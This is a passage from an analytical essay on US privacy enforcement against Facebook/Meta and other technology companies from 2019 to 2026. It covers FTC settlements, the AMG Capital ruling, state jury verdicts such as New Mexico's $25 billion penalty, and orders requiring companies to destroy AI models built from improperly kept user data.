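The rise in Facebook's share price in July is therefore weak evidence that the fine was smaller than Facebook's gain. It is somewhat better evidence for the dissenters' complaint about the business model, because investors who expected the settlement to reduce advertising revenue would probably have sold their shares. Even this is uncertain, since the early reports gave few details beyond the amount of the fine, and the American stock market as a whole also rose that day.

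On the first trading day after the Cambridge Analytica reports in March 2018, Facebook's shares fell by nearly 7%, a loss in market value of about seven times the later fine. Investors presumably feared that users would leave or that governments would regulate the company. If they had been right, the scandal would have cost Facebook far more than the FTC's fine did. But by July 2019 the shares were worth more than before the story broke, so in investors' eyes the reputational damage did not last.

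### Penalties in Britain and for misleading investors

In October 2018 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined Facebook £500,000 over the Cambridge Analytica affair. Facebook earned that much in about a quarter of an hour. The fine was the maximum under the older law, which applied because the conduct predated the General Data Protection Regulation. Under the new law, the maximum would have been about $2.2 billion, based on Facebook's 2018 revenue. Facebook appealed, then agreed a year later to pay without admitting liability.

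The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its own case on the same day as the FTC's settlement. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2019), Facebook told investors from 2016 until mid-March 2018 that someone might misuse its users' data, although it had known since December 2015 that Kogan had sold data on tens of millions of people. Facebook paid $100 million to settle, again without admitting or denying the allegations.

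The SEC's penalty was 2% of the FTC's, but it punished Facebook's statements to investors. A company that hides a privacy failure from the public will often have to hide it from investors too, and the SEC can fine it for that even if it has never signed an FTC order.

Users also sued Facebook. Their case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal but covered Facebook's sharing of data with many other companies, according to *Pretrial Order No. 20* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In 2022 the company agreed to pay $725 million to settle the case. Unlike the FTC's penalty, this money was for users, after legal fees and other costs.

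### The court's approval

The FTC's settlement still needed a judge's approval. EPIC asked to intervene in the case two days after the announcement. It argued that the penalty was too low and that the government should have demanded stronger privacy rules or made Facebook undo its purchases of WhatsApp and Instagram. Other groups wanted more protection for children.

Judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement on April 23, 2020, although he called the alleged conduct "stunning" and "underhanded". He had to decide only whether the terms were fair, reasonable and in the public interest. Because Facebook had admitted nothing and there had been no trial, he could not assume that it had broken the law. He concluded that the settlement cleared "the modest bar of reasonableness", and wrote that he might well have chosen different remedies after a trial.

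Kelly also rejected the argument that the release took rights away from the groups that had complained to the FTC. Those groups had never had the right to enforce the 2012 order, as EPIC had learned in its Google case. He left it to the government to decide whether the release should cover unknown violations.

His approval does not show that $5 billion was enough to deter Facebook, because he did not have to compare the penalty with the company's gain. He said the allegations called into question whether American privacy law was adequate, but he thought this was largely a problem for Congress.

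Facebook then had seven days to pay, more than seven years after it removed the warning from its privacy settings page. Kelly kept the power to enforce the settlement and wrote that he might not accept a similar one if new allegations arose, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook's Record $5B FTC Settlement Wins Court Approval* (2020).

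## 2020 to 2026: federal enforcement after Facebook

If the $5 billion penalty had changed federal practice, later privacy cases should have ended in larger fines or more restrictive orders. Twitter's case is a good test because the government accused Twitter of something Facebook had also done.

### Twitter's security prompts

In 2013 Twitter began asking users for a phone number or email address to protect their accounts. It told them in a pop-up headed "Safeguard your account" that adding a number would help them log in if they lost their password. Twitter used the details for security, but also matched them against advertisers' contact lists so that advertisers could target specific people. More than 140 million users gave Twitter their details between 2013 and 2019, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *Hefty FTC Penalty Against Twitter Reveals Privacy Policy Disclaimers Not Sufficient*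 (2022).

Twitter's privacy policy disclosed that the company used phone numbers and email addresses for targeted advertising. The FTC answered that a broad statement in a long document does not override a specific one made when a user provides the information.

In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle federal charges that it had violated both Section 5 and its 2011 order, which barred it from misrepresenting how it protected users' nonpublic information. The practice behind Twitter's entire fine had carried no civil penalty in Facebook's case, because there the government charged it only as a violation of Section 5.

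The penalty was about 3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.077 billion, or about $1.07 for each affected user. Twitter profited from the violation if using a person's details for advertising earned it more than that, on average, over up to six years. That amount seems low for a company that earned most of its revenue from advertising, but there is no public estimate of the gain.

Wilson and Phillips (2022), two Republican commissioners who had also approved Facebook's settlement, gave the main defense of the Twitter settlement in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson and Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips*. They called the order "a strong one". Twitter had collected details for security, and the order barred it from using them in advertising. It also required a privacy and security programme with outside assessors approved by the FTC. In their view, such duties force a company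 to think about privacy and answer for its failures.

Wilson and Phillips also pointed out that critics had attacked the Facebook settlement for failings that Twitter's shared. Neither order named an executive or changed the company's business model. Twitter's was weaker in some respects, since it made no changes to the board and did not require the chief executive to certify compliance. Its penalty was 3% of annual revenue, compared with 9% for Facebook. They thought the differences were appropriate because the government had alleged more violations by Facebook.

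Commissioners from both parties approved the Twitter settlement, and Wilson and Phillips hoped this would end what they called "unfounded and gratuitous attacks" on the FTC's privacy work. Their point about consistency was fair, since the FTC's new Democratic leadership was willing to use the same kind of settlement, but the vote is not evidence that such settlements work.

Wilson and Phillips's best evidence of deterrence was the timing of Twitter's disclosure. In July 2019, in the Facebook case, the FTC first treated it as unlawful to collect information for security and then use it for advertising. Twitter disclosed its own misuse that October. Wilson and Phillips inferred that Twitter had been "paying attention", which seems plausible and suggests that a settlement with one company can lead others to check whether they are doing the same thing. However, Twitter had been under its own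 order for all six years of the violation, and the order's general ban on misleading users, backed by the threat of civil penalties, had not prevented it.

### Zoom's encryption claims

A company that was not under an FTC order could still expect to pay nothing. Zoom had told users that it protected their video meetings with end-to-end encryption, which means that only the participants have the keys needed to decode a call. In November 2020 the FTC alleged that Zoom kept keys that could have let it access the content of meetings.

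The order became final in February 2021. It required Zoom to run a security programme with protections for users' information, such as encryption, but the company paid no fine. Rohit Chopra dissented again. Wilson and Phillips quote him as calling the order "weak" and its terms "paperwork requirements".

Zoom's claim was much more specific than a general promise to care about security, and the pandemic had made Zoom essential to many businesses and schools. Some customers probably chose it partly because of the claim, though it would be hard to work out how many. The FTC could not fine Zoom for a first violation, but it could have sued for refunds or for the company's unjust gains, as it had done in other consumer cases for decades. The Supreme Court took that option away less than three months later.

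### What the Supreme Court decided in *AMG Capital*

Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC ask a federal court for an injunction against a company that is breaking the law or is about to. From around 1980 the FTC also used it to ask for money. Lower courts generally accepted this, reasoning that a judge who could grant an injunction could also order related remedies, such as repaying customers or surrendering unjust gains. The FTC could therefore recover money in court for a first violation without having to win a case before its own administrative judge.

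In *AMG Capital*, a trial court found that payday loan businesses controlled by Scott Tucker had misled borrowers about what they would have to repay, and ordered him and his companies to pay $1.27 billion. In April 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Section 13(b) did not allow the award.

Section 13(b) mentions only injunctions and covers violations that are happening or about to happen, whereas a refund addresses past violations. The Court also noted that Congress had let the FTC recover money under other sections only if it met certain conditions, which would have had little purpose if the agency could avoid them by using Section 13(b). *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond*, a presentation by two privacy lawyers (Freeman and Bowling, 2026), says the FTC can no longer use the section to obtain restitution or a company's gains.

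Even an injunction may be unavailable if the company has already stopped the violation. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected some of the FTC's antitrust claims against Meta, formerly Facebook, because the company had dropped the challenged restrictions in 2018. The judge read Section 13(b) as covering only ongoing or imminent violations (Congressional Research Service, 2025). If courts apply this reading to privacy, a company could break a promise for years, stop before the FTC sues, and face neither an injunction nor a demand for its gains under that section. The FTC could still seek an administrative order.

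The agency's other ways to recover money are narrower. Besides civil penalties, it can ask a court for consumer redress, such as refunds or damages. For an ordinary deception, though, it must first win a final order in its own administrative process, and then prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Redress is meant to compensate consumers for injuries, so it is poorly suited to cases in which people lost control of their data but no money.

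A company can also agree to pay in a settlement. In 2024 Avast, which claimed its software would protect people's privacy, settled charges that it had sold users' browsing data to more than 100 companies. Avast paid $16.5 million, even though the charges were ordinary deception and unfairness under Section 5. Freeman and Bowling report that $15.3 million of the money went to 103,152 people who submitted claims, or about $148 each. Avast also had to delete the data and any software developed from it, which could cost some companies more than a fine.

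These settlements did not routinely include a payment, however. In January 2026 the FTC finalized an order against General Motors, which it had accused of selling, without adequate consent, data on where and how people drove. Freeman and Bowling list a five-year ban on sharing drivers' data with consumer reporting agencies among the order's main terms, but no payment.

### Would the dissenters' plan have worked?

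*AMG Capital* also bears on the 2019 dissents. Chopra argued that Facebook should pay more than it gained from its violations, and both dissenters wanted the FTC to be readier to go to court. At the time, the FTC could still hope to recover a company's gains under Section 13(b). But a trial would have taken years and might well have been unfinished in April 2021, when the Supreme Court held that Section 13(b) does not allow such recovery.

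The ruling only partly weakens their case, because Facebook was already under an order. On five of the six charges, the government could still have asked for a civil penalty larger than Facebook's gain. On the sixth, about security phone numbers, the FTC could not have used Section 13(b) after *AMG Capital* to take away what Facebook earned from those numbers.

The bigger effect was on companies with no order against them. In 2011, Chris Hoofnagle urged the FTC to make Facebook give up what it had earned by opening users' profiles, but the agency chose not to. Ten years later, doing so would have been much harder.

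### The attempt to rewrite Meta's order

In May 2023 the FTC tried to rewrite the company's order through its own procedures, an option Chopra had raised in 2019. The FTC Act allows this when conditions have changed or the public interest requires it.

The FTC relied partly on one of the stronger outside assessments it had demanded in the 2019 settlement. The assessor reviewed Meta's privacy programme from October 2020 to April 2021 and found gaps and weaknesses that the FTC considered a substantial risk to the public. The FTC also alleged that Meta had let apps keep receiving some users' nonpublic information after those users had not opened the apps for 90 days, contrary to what it had told them. Coding errors in Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children, had also let children communicate with people their parents had not approved.

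The FTC proposed to bar Meta from using minors' data to target ads or feed its algorithms, according to MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*. Meta also could not have released a new or modified product until an assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. These terms would have limited how Meta made money, a restriction the dissenters had found missing in 2019.

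Meta disputed the allegations. The FTC's rules gave the company thirty days to respond, but the agency's timeline of the case, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), shows six extensions. Meta answered on April 1, 2024, almost eleven months after the FTC made its proposal.

By then Meta had also gone to court twice. In November 2023 Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the 2019 settlement, ruled that he had no jurisdiction over changes to the FTC's order. Meta sued again two days later, arguing that the FTC's proceedings were unconstitutional. Another judge and the appeals court both refused to halt them while that case went on.

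At a hearing in November 2024, Meta's lawyer argued that the FTC could not make its proposed changes even if all the allegations were true, according to an FTC transcript (2024). Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, a Republican, also had doubts and asked why the agency had not tried to have Meta held in contempt of court. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that he found it strange to "rewrite the order" when someone violates it.

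### The January 2025 decision

On January 10, 2025, the commissioners rejected four of Meta's arguments in the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025).

Meta had argued that the FTC could change only orders issued after a hearing, and that a consent order involves no hearing. The commissioners answered that the law allows the FTC to change any order issued under Section 5, and that a company that settles gives up its right to a hearing. Meta also relied on an FTC rule that settlement agreements must state that the order can be modified, which the 2020 documents did not do. The commissioners replied that the power to change orders comes from the statute, so omitting the statement could not remove it.

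Third, Meta argued that the FTC was really trying to enforce the order, which only a court can do. The commissioners agreed that only a court can impose penalties, but said they were considering new duties rather than punishment for past conduct. Finally, Meta compared the settlement to a contract, which one side cannot change alone. The commissioners replied that under the agreement Facebook signed in 2011, the order could be "altered, modified, or set aside" in the same way as other orders.

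The decision did not settle whether the facts justified any changes, or whether the 2020 terms were the FTC's or the court's. Ferguson voted for the result but wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that "order modification is not enforcement," because it cannot compel a company to comply. If Meta had ignored its old duties, new ones would help only if the government was willing to enforce them in court.

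The FTC may have had trouble seeking money for some of the conduct. MediaPost dates the Messenger Kids errors to between 2017 and 2019, and the government had released Facebook from claims that it violated the 2012 order before June 12, 2019. That release did not cover the weaknesses the assessor found in 2020 and 2021, but the five-year deadline for seeking a civil penalty over them had probably passed by late 2026, unless the weaknesses continued or Meta had agreed to extend the deadline.

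### Whose order is it?

The 2019 settlement had two parts. A five-page court order required Facebook to pay the penalty and consent to new terms from the FTC. Those terms were in Attachment A, which the FTC issued as its own order a few days after Judge Kelly approved the settlement. Kelly ruled in 2023 that the attachment was not part of his order.

The federal appeals court in Washington reversed him on May 16, 2025. Randolph (2025), writing the opinion in *United States v. Facebook, Inc.*, found the documents unclear. Attachment A had the FTC's heading and docket number, but its first page also referred to the jurisdiction of "this Court".

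Randolph relied mainly on what Kelly had written in 2020. Kelly wrote that his order imposed the new restrictions on Facebook and spelled out its obligations "precisely", although almost all of those obligations were in Attachment A. He also warned Facebook that it would be treated more harshly if it broke the amended terms. The appeals court concluded that the attachment was part of Kelly's order and that he had kept jurisdiction over it.

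The appeals court did not decide whether the FTC could still change the terms. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, a legal blog post, describes the ruling as barring the agency from modifying the order, but Randolph sent Meta's arguments back to Kelly to decide.

Meta then renewed its request for an injunction, arguing that the FTC "may not modify a final judgment" of a federal court. The government opposed the request in April 2026. It argued that the law already let the FTC change its own orders when Meta agreed to settle, and that an appeals court could review any change afterwards (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening* (Yuan and Swift, 2026) notes that Meta could be barred from using minors' data to train AI or target ads.

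In November 2026 Meta's lawyer told Judge Kelly that his court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. Kelly had apparently not ruled by early December.

### How long an order keeps its force

If Meta wins, the FTC will have to ask Judge Kelly for any new terms, and judges are reluctant to change final judgments. But Meta would also have established that its privacy duties are part of a court order, which might make them easier to enforce, because a company that disobeys a court order can be held in contempt.

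If the government wins, the FTC can resume its own proceedings. It would still have to decide whether the facts justify new terms, and Meta could then appeal. The FTC did not win in the appeals court, and Swift (2025), in *US FTC says it has authority to modify Meta 2020 privacy settlement*, had thought that even with a win there the agency might be years away from imposing sanctions.

Chopra's alternative to the 2019 settlement has been very slow, and the delay has already hurt the FTC. The order lasts twenty years from April 2020, and the two sides have spent more than a sixth of that time arguing about the FTC's power to change it. Meanwhile, Meta has operated without the proposed limits on minors' data.

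Control by a court could also protect an order from being weakened, since an agency that can tighten an order on its own may also be able to loosen it. The FTC's leadership changes, and the agency now has less independence from the president. Donald Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and by May 2026 only two of its five seats were filled, according to Freeman and Bowling. Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC* reported that the Supreme Court ended the commissioners' protection from presidential control in June 2026. After the 2024 election, Insurance Journal thought the government might drop the Meta case, but so far it has not.

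In September 2026 a federal judge refused to approve a settlement between the FTC and TikTok that would have cancelled an earlier consent decree against the company, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

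## 2022 to 2026: state lawsuits and jury verdicts

Starting in 2022, state attorneys general and private lawyers won sums from Google and Meta that the FTC could not have sought as penalties for a first violation.

### Google's second location setting

Google accounts had a setting called Location History, which recorded where users had been. A Google help page said that users could turn it off at any time and that, with it off, "the places you go are no longer stored". In August 2018 the Associated Press reported that this was false. With Location History off, Google still stored users' locations under a separate setting, Web & App Activity, for example when they opened Google Maps or ran a search. That setting was on by default, and its name did not suggest that it involved location. Google corrected the help page within days.

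In November 2022, Google agreed to pay $391.5 million to forty states that had investigated it together. This was then the largest privacy settlement won by a group of state attorneys general. It covered only location tracking, which the states said Google had misrepresented since at least 2014. Whenever users changed a location setting, Google also had to tell them more about what it stored. The payment averaged under $10 million per state and equaled less than two and a half days of 2022 profit for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A month earlier, Arizona, which had sued on its own in 2020, had settled for $85 million.

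Texas also sued alone, and in May 2025 Google agreed to pay it $1.375 billion, three and a half times what the 40 states had shared. But the Texas settlement covered not only location tracking but also Google's Incognito browsing mode and voice and face data that Google had allegedly collected without consent. No breakdown of the sum is public. The voice and face claims may well account for much of it, because the Texas law on such data allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and Meta had paid the state $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle a case under the same law. Google admitted nothing and said it would not have to change any products. The settlement equaled about five days of Alphabet's 2024 profit.

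### Incognito and the tracking switch

Incognito is the private-browsing mode in Google's Chrome browser. Google told users who opened an Incognito window that they could now "browse privately" and warned them that websites, employers and internet providers might still see their activity. The warning did not name Google, although many websites contained Google's advertising and analytics code, which kept sending data to Google while people browsed in Incognito.

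Users sued Google in 2020 over data collection in Incognito mode, seeking at least $5 billion. In the 2024 settlement, Google agreed to delete or anonymize billions of records, describe Incognito more accurately and, for five years, let Incognito users block third-party cookies by default. It paid the users no damages. The judge had ruled in 2022 that they could seek changes to Google's conduct as a group, but not damages, because some of them might have known about the data collection and accepted it. They kept the right to sue individually, but few people will hire a lawyer over a claim that may be worth only several dollars.

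A similar lawsuit, *Rodriguez v. Google*, did reach a jury. It also concerned the Web & App Activity setting, this time its use as a general switch for tracking. People who had turned it off complained that Google still collected data on what they did in other companies' apps, through software it supplied to the app makers. Google replied that it did not link this data to anyone's identity.

In September 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found that Google had invaded the privacy of about 98 million people and awarded them $425 million. That is about $4.30 each, or about $2.85 after $146.8 million in lawyers' fees. The users had asked for more than $31 billion. The jury also found that Google had not acted with malice, which ruled out punitive damages.

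In 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to overturn the verdict, and Google appealed. He also refused to order Google to give up $2.36 billion, the users' estimate of its profit from the data. This is one of the few public estimates of what a company gained from a privacy violation, though it came from the users, who were seeking the money. If it is right, the verdict amounted to only 18% of the gain, and Google would have profited even if it had been certain of losing the case.

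### New Mexico takes Meta to trial

New Mexico sued Facebook in 2021 over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The FTC had released Facebook from federal claims in 2019, but it could not give up a state's claims. New Mexico's case was also broader than the FTC's, because it covered what Facebook had told the public about hate speech and misinformation as well as about data.

The state relied on its Unfair Practices Act, which bans businesses from knowingly making false or misleading statements in connection with selling goods or services. A statement breaks the Act if it "may, tends to or does deceive or mislead any person", so the state does not have to prove that anyone was fooled. The same is true under the FTC's policy. A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for a willful violation.

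On September 25, 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that 26 of the 29 statements it considered were misleading. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) sorts them into five categories, covering users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, whether Facebook enforced its rules equally, and its promised investigation of app developers. One statement, made by Mark Zuckerberg in 2010, was "We do not and never will sell any of your information to anyone." The jury found willful violations in every category. It also found one "unconscionable" practice in each, meaning a practice by which Facebook took grossly unfair advantage of people's lack of knowledge.

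Facebook's promise to investigate accounted for more violations than any other category, over 18.1 million of the 43.9 million total. After the scandal broke, Facebook said it would audit suspicious apps, ban developers who had misused data and notify everyone affected. Judge Francis Mathew later found that it had notified the users of just two apps out of thousands, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). Apps linked to misuse had reached the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans.

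Facebook made these promises to calm the public after an earlier failure. A company in that position has a strong reason to promise a lot, and users have no way to check whether it has audited an app. In 2010 the FTC closed its inquiry into Google Street View partly because Google gave similar assurances. New Mexico's verdict suggests that such assurances can be the most expensive statements a company makes, at least where a state can seek penalties for them.

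Mathew also found that Facebook had continued to make some promises after employees warned that it could not keep them. He quoted a private email about the launch of a privacy change, in which Zuckerberg said to give people a chance to change their settings "but obviously don't encourage it". Evidence like this rarely became public in the FTC's cases because nearly all of them settled before trial.

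### How the judge reached $25 billion

The jury counted one violation for every person in the potential audience of each misleading statement. That audience was Facebook's users in New Mexico for some statements and all the state's residents for others, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). The state had about 1.4 million active Facebook users and 2.1 million residents in 2020. A single statement aimed at the whole state could therefore count as 2.1 million violations, with a maximum penalty of $10.5 billion.

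Adding up the 26 statements gave 43,899,720 violations. At $5,000 each, the maximum was

43,899,720 × $5,000 = $219,498,600,000

On October 21 Mathew ruled that the violations justified this amount, then reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion. The judgment carries 15% annual interest until Meta pays, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). Mathew put off deciding whether to order changes to Meta's conduct, such as the independent monitor the state wants.

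Explaining the size of the penalty, Mathew wrote that the wrongdoing "goes to the heart of Facebook's core business practices". He connected it to how the company "induces people onto the platform and ultimately keeps them there", in a passage quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fined $25B Over Privacy, Content Moderation* (2026). Rohit Chopra made a similar argument in 2019, blaming Facebook's violations on its business model.

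The money will go to the state's schools, and none of it to Facebook users. Attorney General Raúl Torrez said that more than 350,000 New Mexicans may have had their data taken in the Cambridge Analytica harvest, and that his office would work with the court to notify them. For most of them, the notice would come about twelve years after the harvest.

### Meta's grounds for appeal

Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the company was confident it would win on appeal. He called the lawsuit "a tax on speech" and said the ruling made it "all but impossible to do business in the state of New Mexico". By early December there were no reports that Meta had filed its appeal or that a court had put the penalty on hold.

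The count of violations looks like the weakest part of the judgment. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, called it the most vulnerable point because the state had not proved that any particular person saw or relied on the statements (Knauth and Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). The Act's wording helps New Mexico show that a misleading statement is a violation, but it helps much less with the claim that one statement is 2.1 million violations. The FTC also reached a very large count, about 900 million, in its 2019 case against Facebook, but it counted the times someone had actually viewed a page.

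Meta also argues that the Act does not protect people who were not using Facebook, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Eric Goldman, of Santa Clara University's law school, raised the problem of double counting, asking Knauth and Jones, "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?"

These objections would have very different effects on the penalty:

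| What counts as a violation | Violations | Maximum, at $5,000 each | At Mathew's rate of about $570 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each potential viewer of each statement (the jury's count) | 43.9 million | $219.5 billion | $25 billion |
| Each Facebook user, for each of the 26 statements | 36.4 million | $182 billion | $20.7 billion |
| Each Facebook user, once | 1.4 million | $7 billion | $0.8 billion |
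| Each person in the Cambridge Analytica harvest, once | 350,000 | $1.75 billion | $0.2 billion |

If the courts left out people who did not use Facebook, the maximum would still be far above $25 billion, so Mathew could impose the same penalty again. But if they allow only one violation per user, the maximum falls to $7 billion and the judgment cannot stand. New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta shows how much the counting method matters. In March 2026 a jury applying the same Act found only 75,000 violations and awarded the full $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, according to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court (2026).

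Meta's other main argument is that the penalty violates the US Constitution's ban on excessive fines. Under the Supreme Court's test, a fine is excessive if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offense. Daryl Lim, of Penn State Dickinson Law, pointed out that size alone does not make the penalty unlawful, because the state's legislature chose to allow a penalty for each willful violation. Goldman replied, in effect, that Meta was unlikely to have caused so much financial harm in one small state.

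A rough calculation supports Goldman. Meta took in about $214 per user in the United States and Canada in 2021, more than in any earlier year. If it had earned that much from each of its 1.4 million New Mexico users every year from 2010 to 2021, the period the statements cover, its revenue from the state would have totaled about $3.6 billion. The true figure must be much lower, since Meta earned far less per user in the early years. The penalty is therefore at least seven times Meta's revenue from New Mexicans over those twelve years, and most of that revenue had nothing to do with the violations.

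The state can partly answer this by noting that Mathew imposed only 11% of the maximum. It can also point out that harm to privacy is not mainly financial. Still, a reduction on appeal seems more likely than not.

### A comparison with the 2019 penalty

The New Mexico penalty is five times what Facebook paid to settle the FTC's case, but Meta has grown a great deal since then. It earned $60.46 billion in profit on revenue of $200.97 billion in 2025, according to *Facebook parent Meta earns $201 billion in 2025* (2026).

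| | FTC, 2019 | New Mexico, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| Share of the previous year's profit | 23% | 41% |
| Share of the previous year's revenue | 9% | 12% |
| Share of the legal maximum | 0.01% | 11% |
| Penalty per violation | $5.56 | about $570 |
| Penalty per resident | about $15 | about $11,900 |

The new penalty is less than twice as large relative to profit, and only about a third larger relative to revenue. At its 2025 rate, Meta earns $25 billion in about five months. The change in the last row is larger. If every state won as much per resident as New Mexico did, the total would be about $3.9 trillion, roughly twice what Meta is worth.

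Part of the $25 billion is for statements about hate speech and misinformation, which are not privacy promises. But at $570 per violation, Facebook's promise to investigate app developers alone accounts for about $10.3 billion, twice the FTC's penalty for all of the company's violations.

Randi McGinn, a lawyer for New Mexico, had urged Mathew to address Meta in "the only language it understands", meaning money and the stock price. But ABC News reported that Meta's shares were trading 2% higher after the announcement, and they later rose by as much as 7%, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

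As with the FTC settlement, this does not mean the penalty was harmless. Meta published its quarterly results a few hours after the ruling, and its revenue beat expectations. The results included a $9.89 billion legal charge, but Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) attributes it to a separate settlement over teenagers' mental health. Investors had also known since September that the penalty could be as high as $219 billion, and since early October that the state wanted at least $35 billion, so $25 billion may have come as a relief. Many of them probably also expect Meta to pay much less in the end. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, called the ruling costly but unlikely to affect the company's value, because Meta would probably appeal and delay the outcome.

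### One state among fifty

To deter violations, New Mexico's penalty has to outweigh more than Meta's gain in that state. Facebook made the same statements nationwide and gave developers data on users everywhere, so it could not have chosen to break its promises only in New Mexico. The relevant comparison is between the company's total gain from the violations and the total it had to pay for them.

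Before the New Mexico case, Meta's main American payments over Cambridge Analytica and related data sharing were $5 billion to the FTC, $100 million to the SEC, $725 million for users and $459.2 million for other states, or about $6.3 billion in all. That is about 1.4% of Facebook's worldwide revenue from 2010 to 2021, which was roughly $448 billion. Ignoring costs, the violations were profitable if they brought in more than that share. Adding New Mexico's $25 billion raises the threshold to 7%. New Mexico's judgment alone would make up about four-fifths of the total punishment, and it is the only large part that Meta has not yet had to pay.

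The other states followed the older pattern and settled. In August 2026 Meta reached a child-safety settlement of up to $18 billion with nearly every state, and the $459.2 million for Cambridge Analytica was part of the same deal. The Straits Times reports that this money settled lawsuits by six states, while Hendricks writes that it resolved cases from 46 states and two territories. Both may be right if most of the states gave up their claims without ever having sued. According to ABC News, the 48 states that signed released Meta from future liability over the scandal. Only New Mexico and Florida stayed out. New Mexico's award is 54 times what the others got for their Cambridge Analytica claims, but they settled before the verdict, without knowing how a jury would react.

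Torrez said the $5,000 limit in the law behind the award had not changed in more than 50 years, and he wants the legislature to raise it. A higher limit would help in cases with few violations, but it would have made no difference here because Mathew imposed barely a tenth of the maximum. New Mexico could have used the law to seek a huge penalty at any time since the scandal broke. Unlike the other states, it refused to settle and persuaded a jury.

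In the earlier cases, companies paid agreed sums and admitted nothing. Now a jury has found that one of the largest technology companies willfully misled the public, and attorneys general can cite that verdict when they negotiate with similar companies. How much it helps them depends on the appeal. If the courts uphold the jury's method of counting violations, almost any state with a similar law could seek billions in penalties from a company with millions of users over a single false statement. If the courts require proof that each person saw the statement, most states will probably go back to settling for sums like those Google paid in 2022.

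Even a small chance of such a verdict can matter to a company. If the company sees a 10% chance that one state will win $25 billion and keep it, its expected penalty rises by $2.5 billion, half of what Facebook paid the FTC. But a company can reduce that risk cheaply by settling with nearly all the states at once, as Meta tried to do.

### What the delay costs

The oldest of the 26 statements dates from 2010, and Kogan's app collected its data in 2014. Torrez expects the appeal to take three or four years. If Meta loses after four, it will pay in 2030, with 15% interest for each year since the judgment:

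$25 billion + 4 × $3.75 billion = $40 billion

The interest discourages Meta from appealing just to delay payment. If Meta can earn 10% a year on its money, owing $40 billion in four years is equivalent to owing about $27.3 billion today, which is more than the $25 billion it could pay now. Leaving aside legal fees, appealing makes financial sense only if Meta sees more than about a 9% chance of having the penalty thrown out, or a larger chance of a partial cut. Given the doubts about the count, Meta almost certainly thinks its chances are good enough.

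However, the interest starts only in October 2026, so it does not offset the delay before then. Suppose a company deciding in 2014 whether to keep a privacy promise discounts future money at 10% per year. A $40 billion payment in 2030 would be worth about $8.7 billion to it in 2014. The company would then multiply that by the chance that someone discovers the violation, a state sues and refuses to settle, and the award survives every appeal. If that chance is 5%, the expected penalty is about $435 million, or roughly 3.5% of Facebook's 2014 revenue of $12.5 billion.

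Delay also shifts the punishment away from the people who made the decisions. Sheryl Sandberg, who made some of the statements, stepped down as chief operating officer in 2022, and many of the shareholders who will pay bought their shares long after the violations. An executive who expects to leave within five years has little personal reason to worry about a judgment that may be fifteen years away.

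## 2021 to 2026: AI companies' promises about user data

AI gives companies an extra reason to keep data they have promised to delete. Photos, recordings and chats can improve a model, and the improvement remains even if the company deletes the originals. Regulators have therefore had to decide what should happen to the model as well as the data.

### Everalbum's face recognition

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever, which could group pictures by the people in them. The company told users it would apply face recognition only if they switched the feature on. According to the FTC, it turned the feature on automatically for most users and gave them no way to turn it off. Everalbum also promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely.

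Everalbum used photos from its Ever app to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses under the name Ever AI and later Paravision, according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication.

The company made an exception for users in the European Union, Illinois, Texas and Washington, whom it asked before using face recognition. All of these places had laws on biometric data, and in Illinois people could sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Everalbum seems to have respected users' choices only where a law, and not just its own promise, required it to. One small company doesn't prove much, but it is rare to see the same product offered at the same time with and without a specific legal duty.

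The FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum in January 2021 and finalized it that May. The company paid nothing, but it had to get users' express consent before using face recognition on their photos, delete the photos of users who had left, and destroy the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

Commissioner Chopra called this "an important course correction" because the FTC had previously let violators keep the technology they built, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Will Delete Facial Recognition Data To Settle FTC Complaint*. He also regretted that Everalbum paid no penalty. The FTC had ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete its algorithms in 2019, but that firm was already bankrupt, while Everalbum was still selling its technology.

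### What it costs to lose a model

In the Facebook case, nobody could say publicly how much the company had gained. An order to destroy a model partly avoids this problem, because the FTC can take away the product built with the data without estimating what the data was worth.

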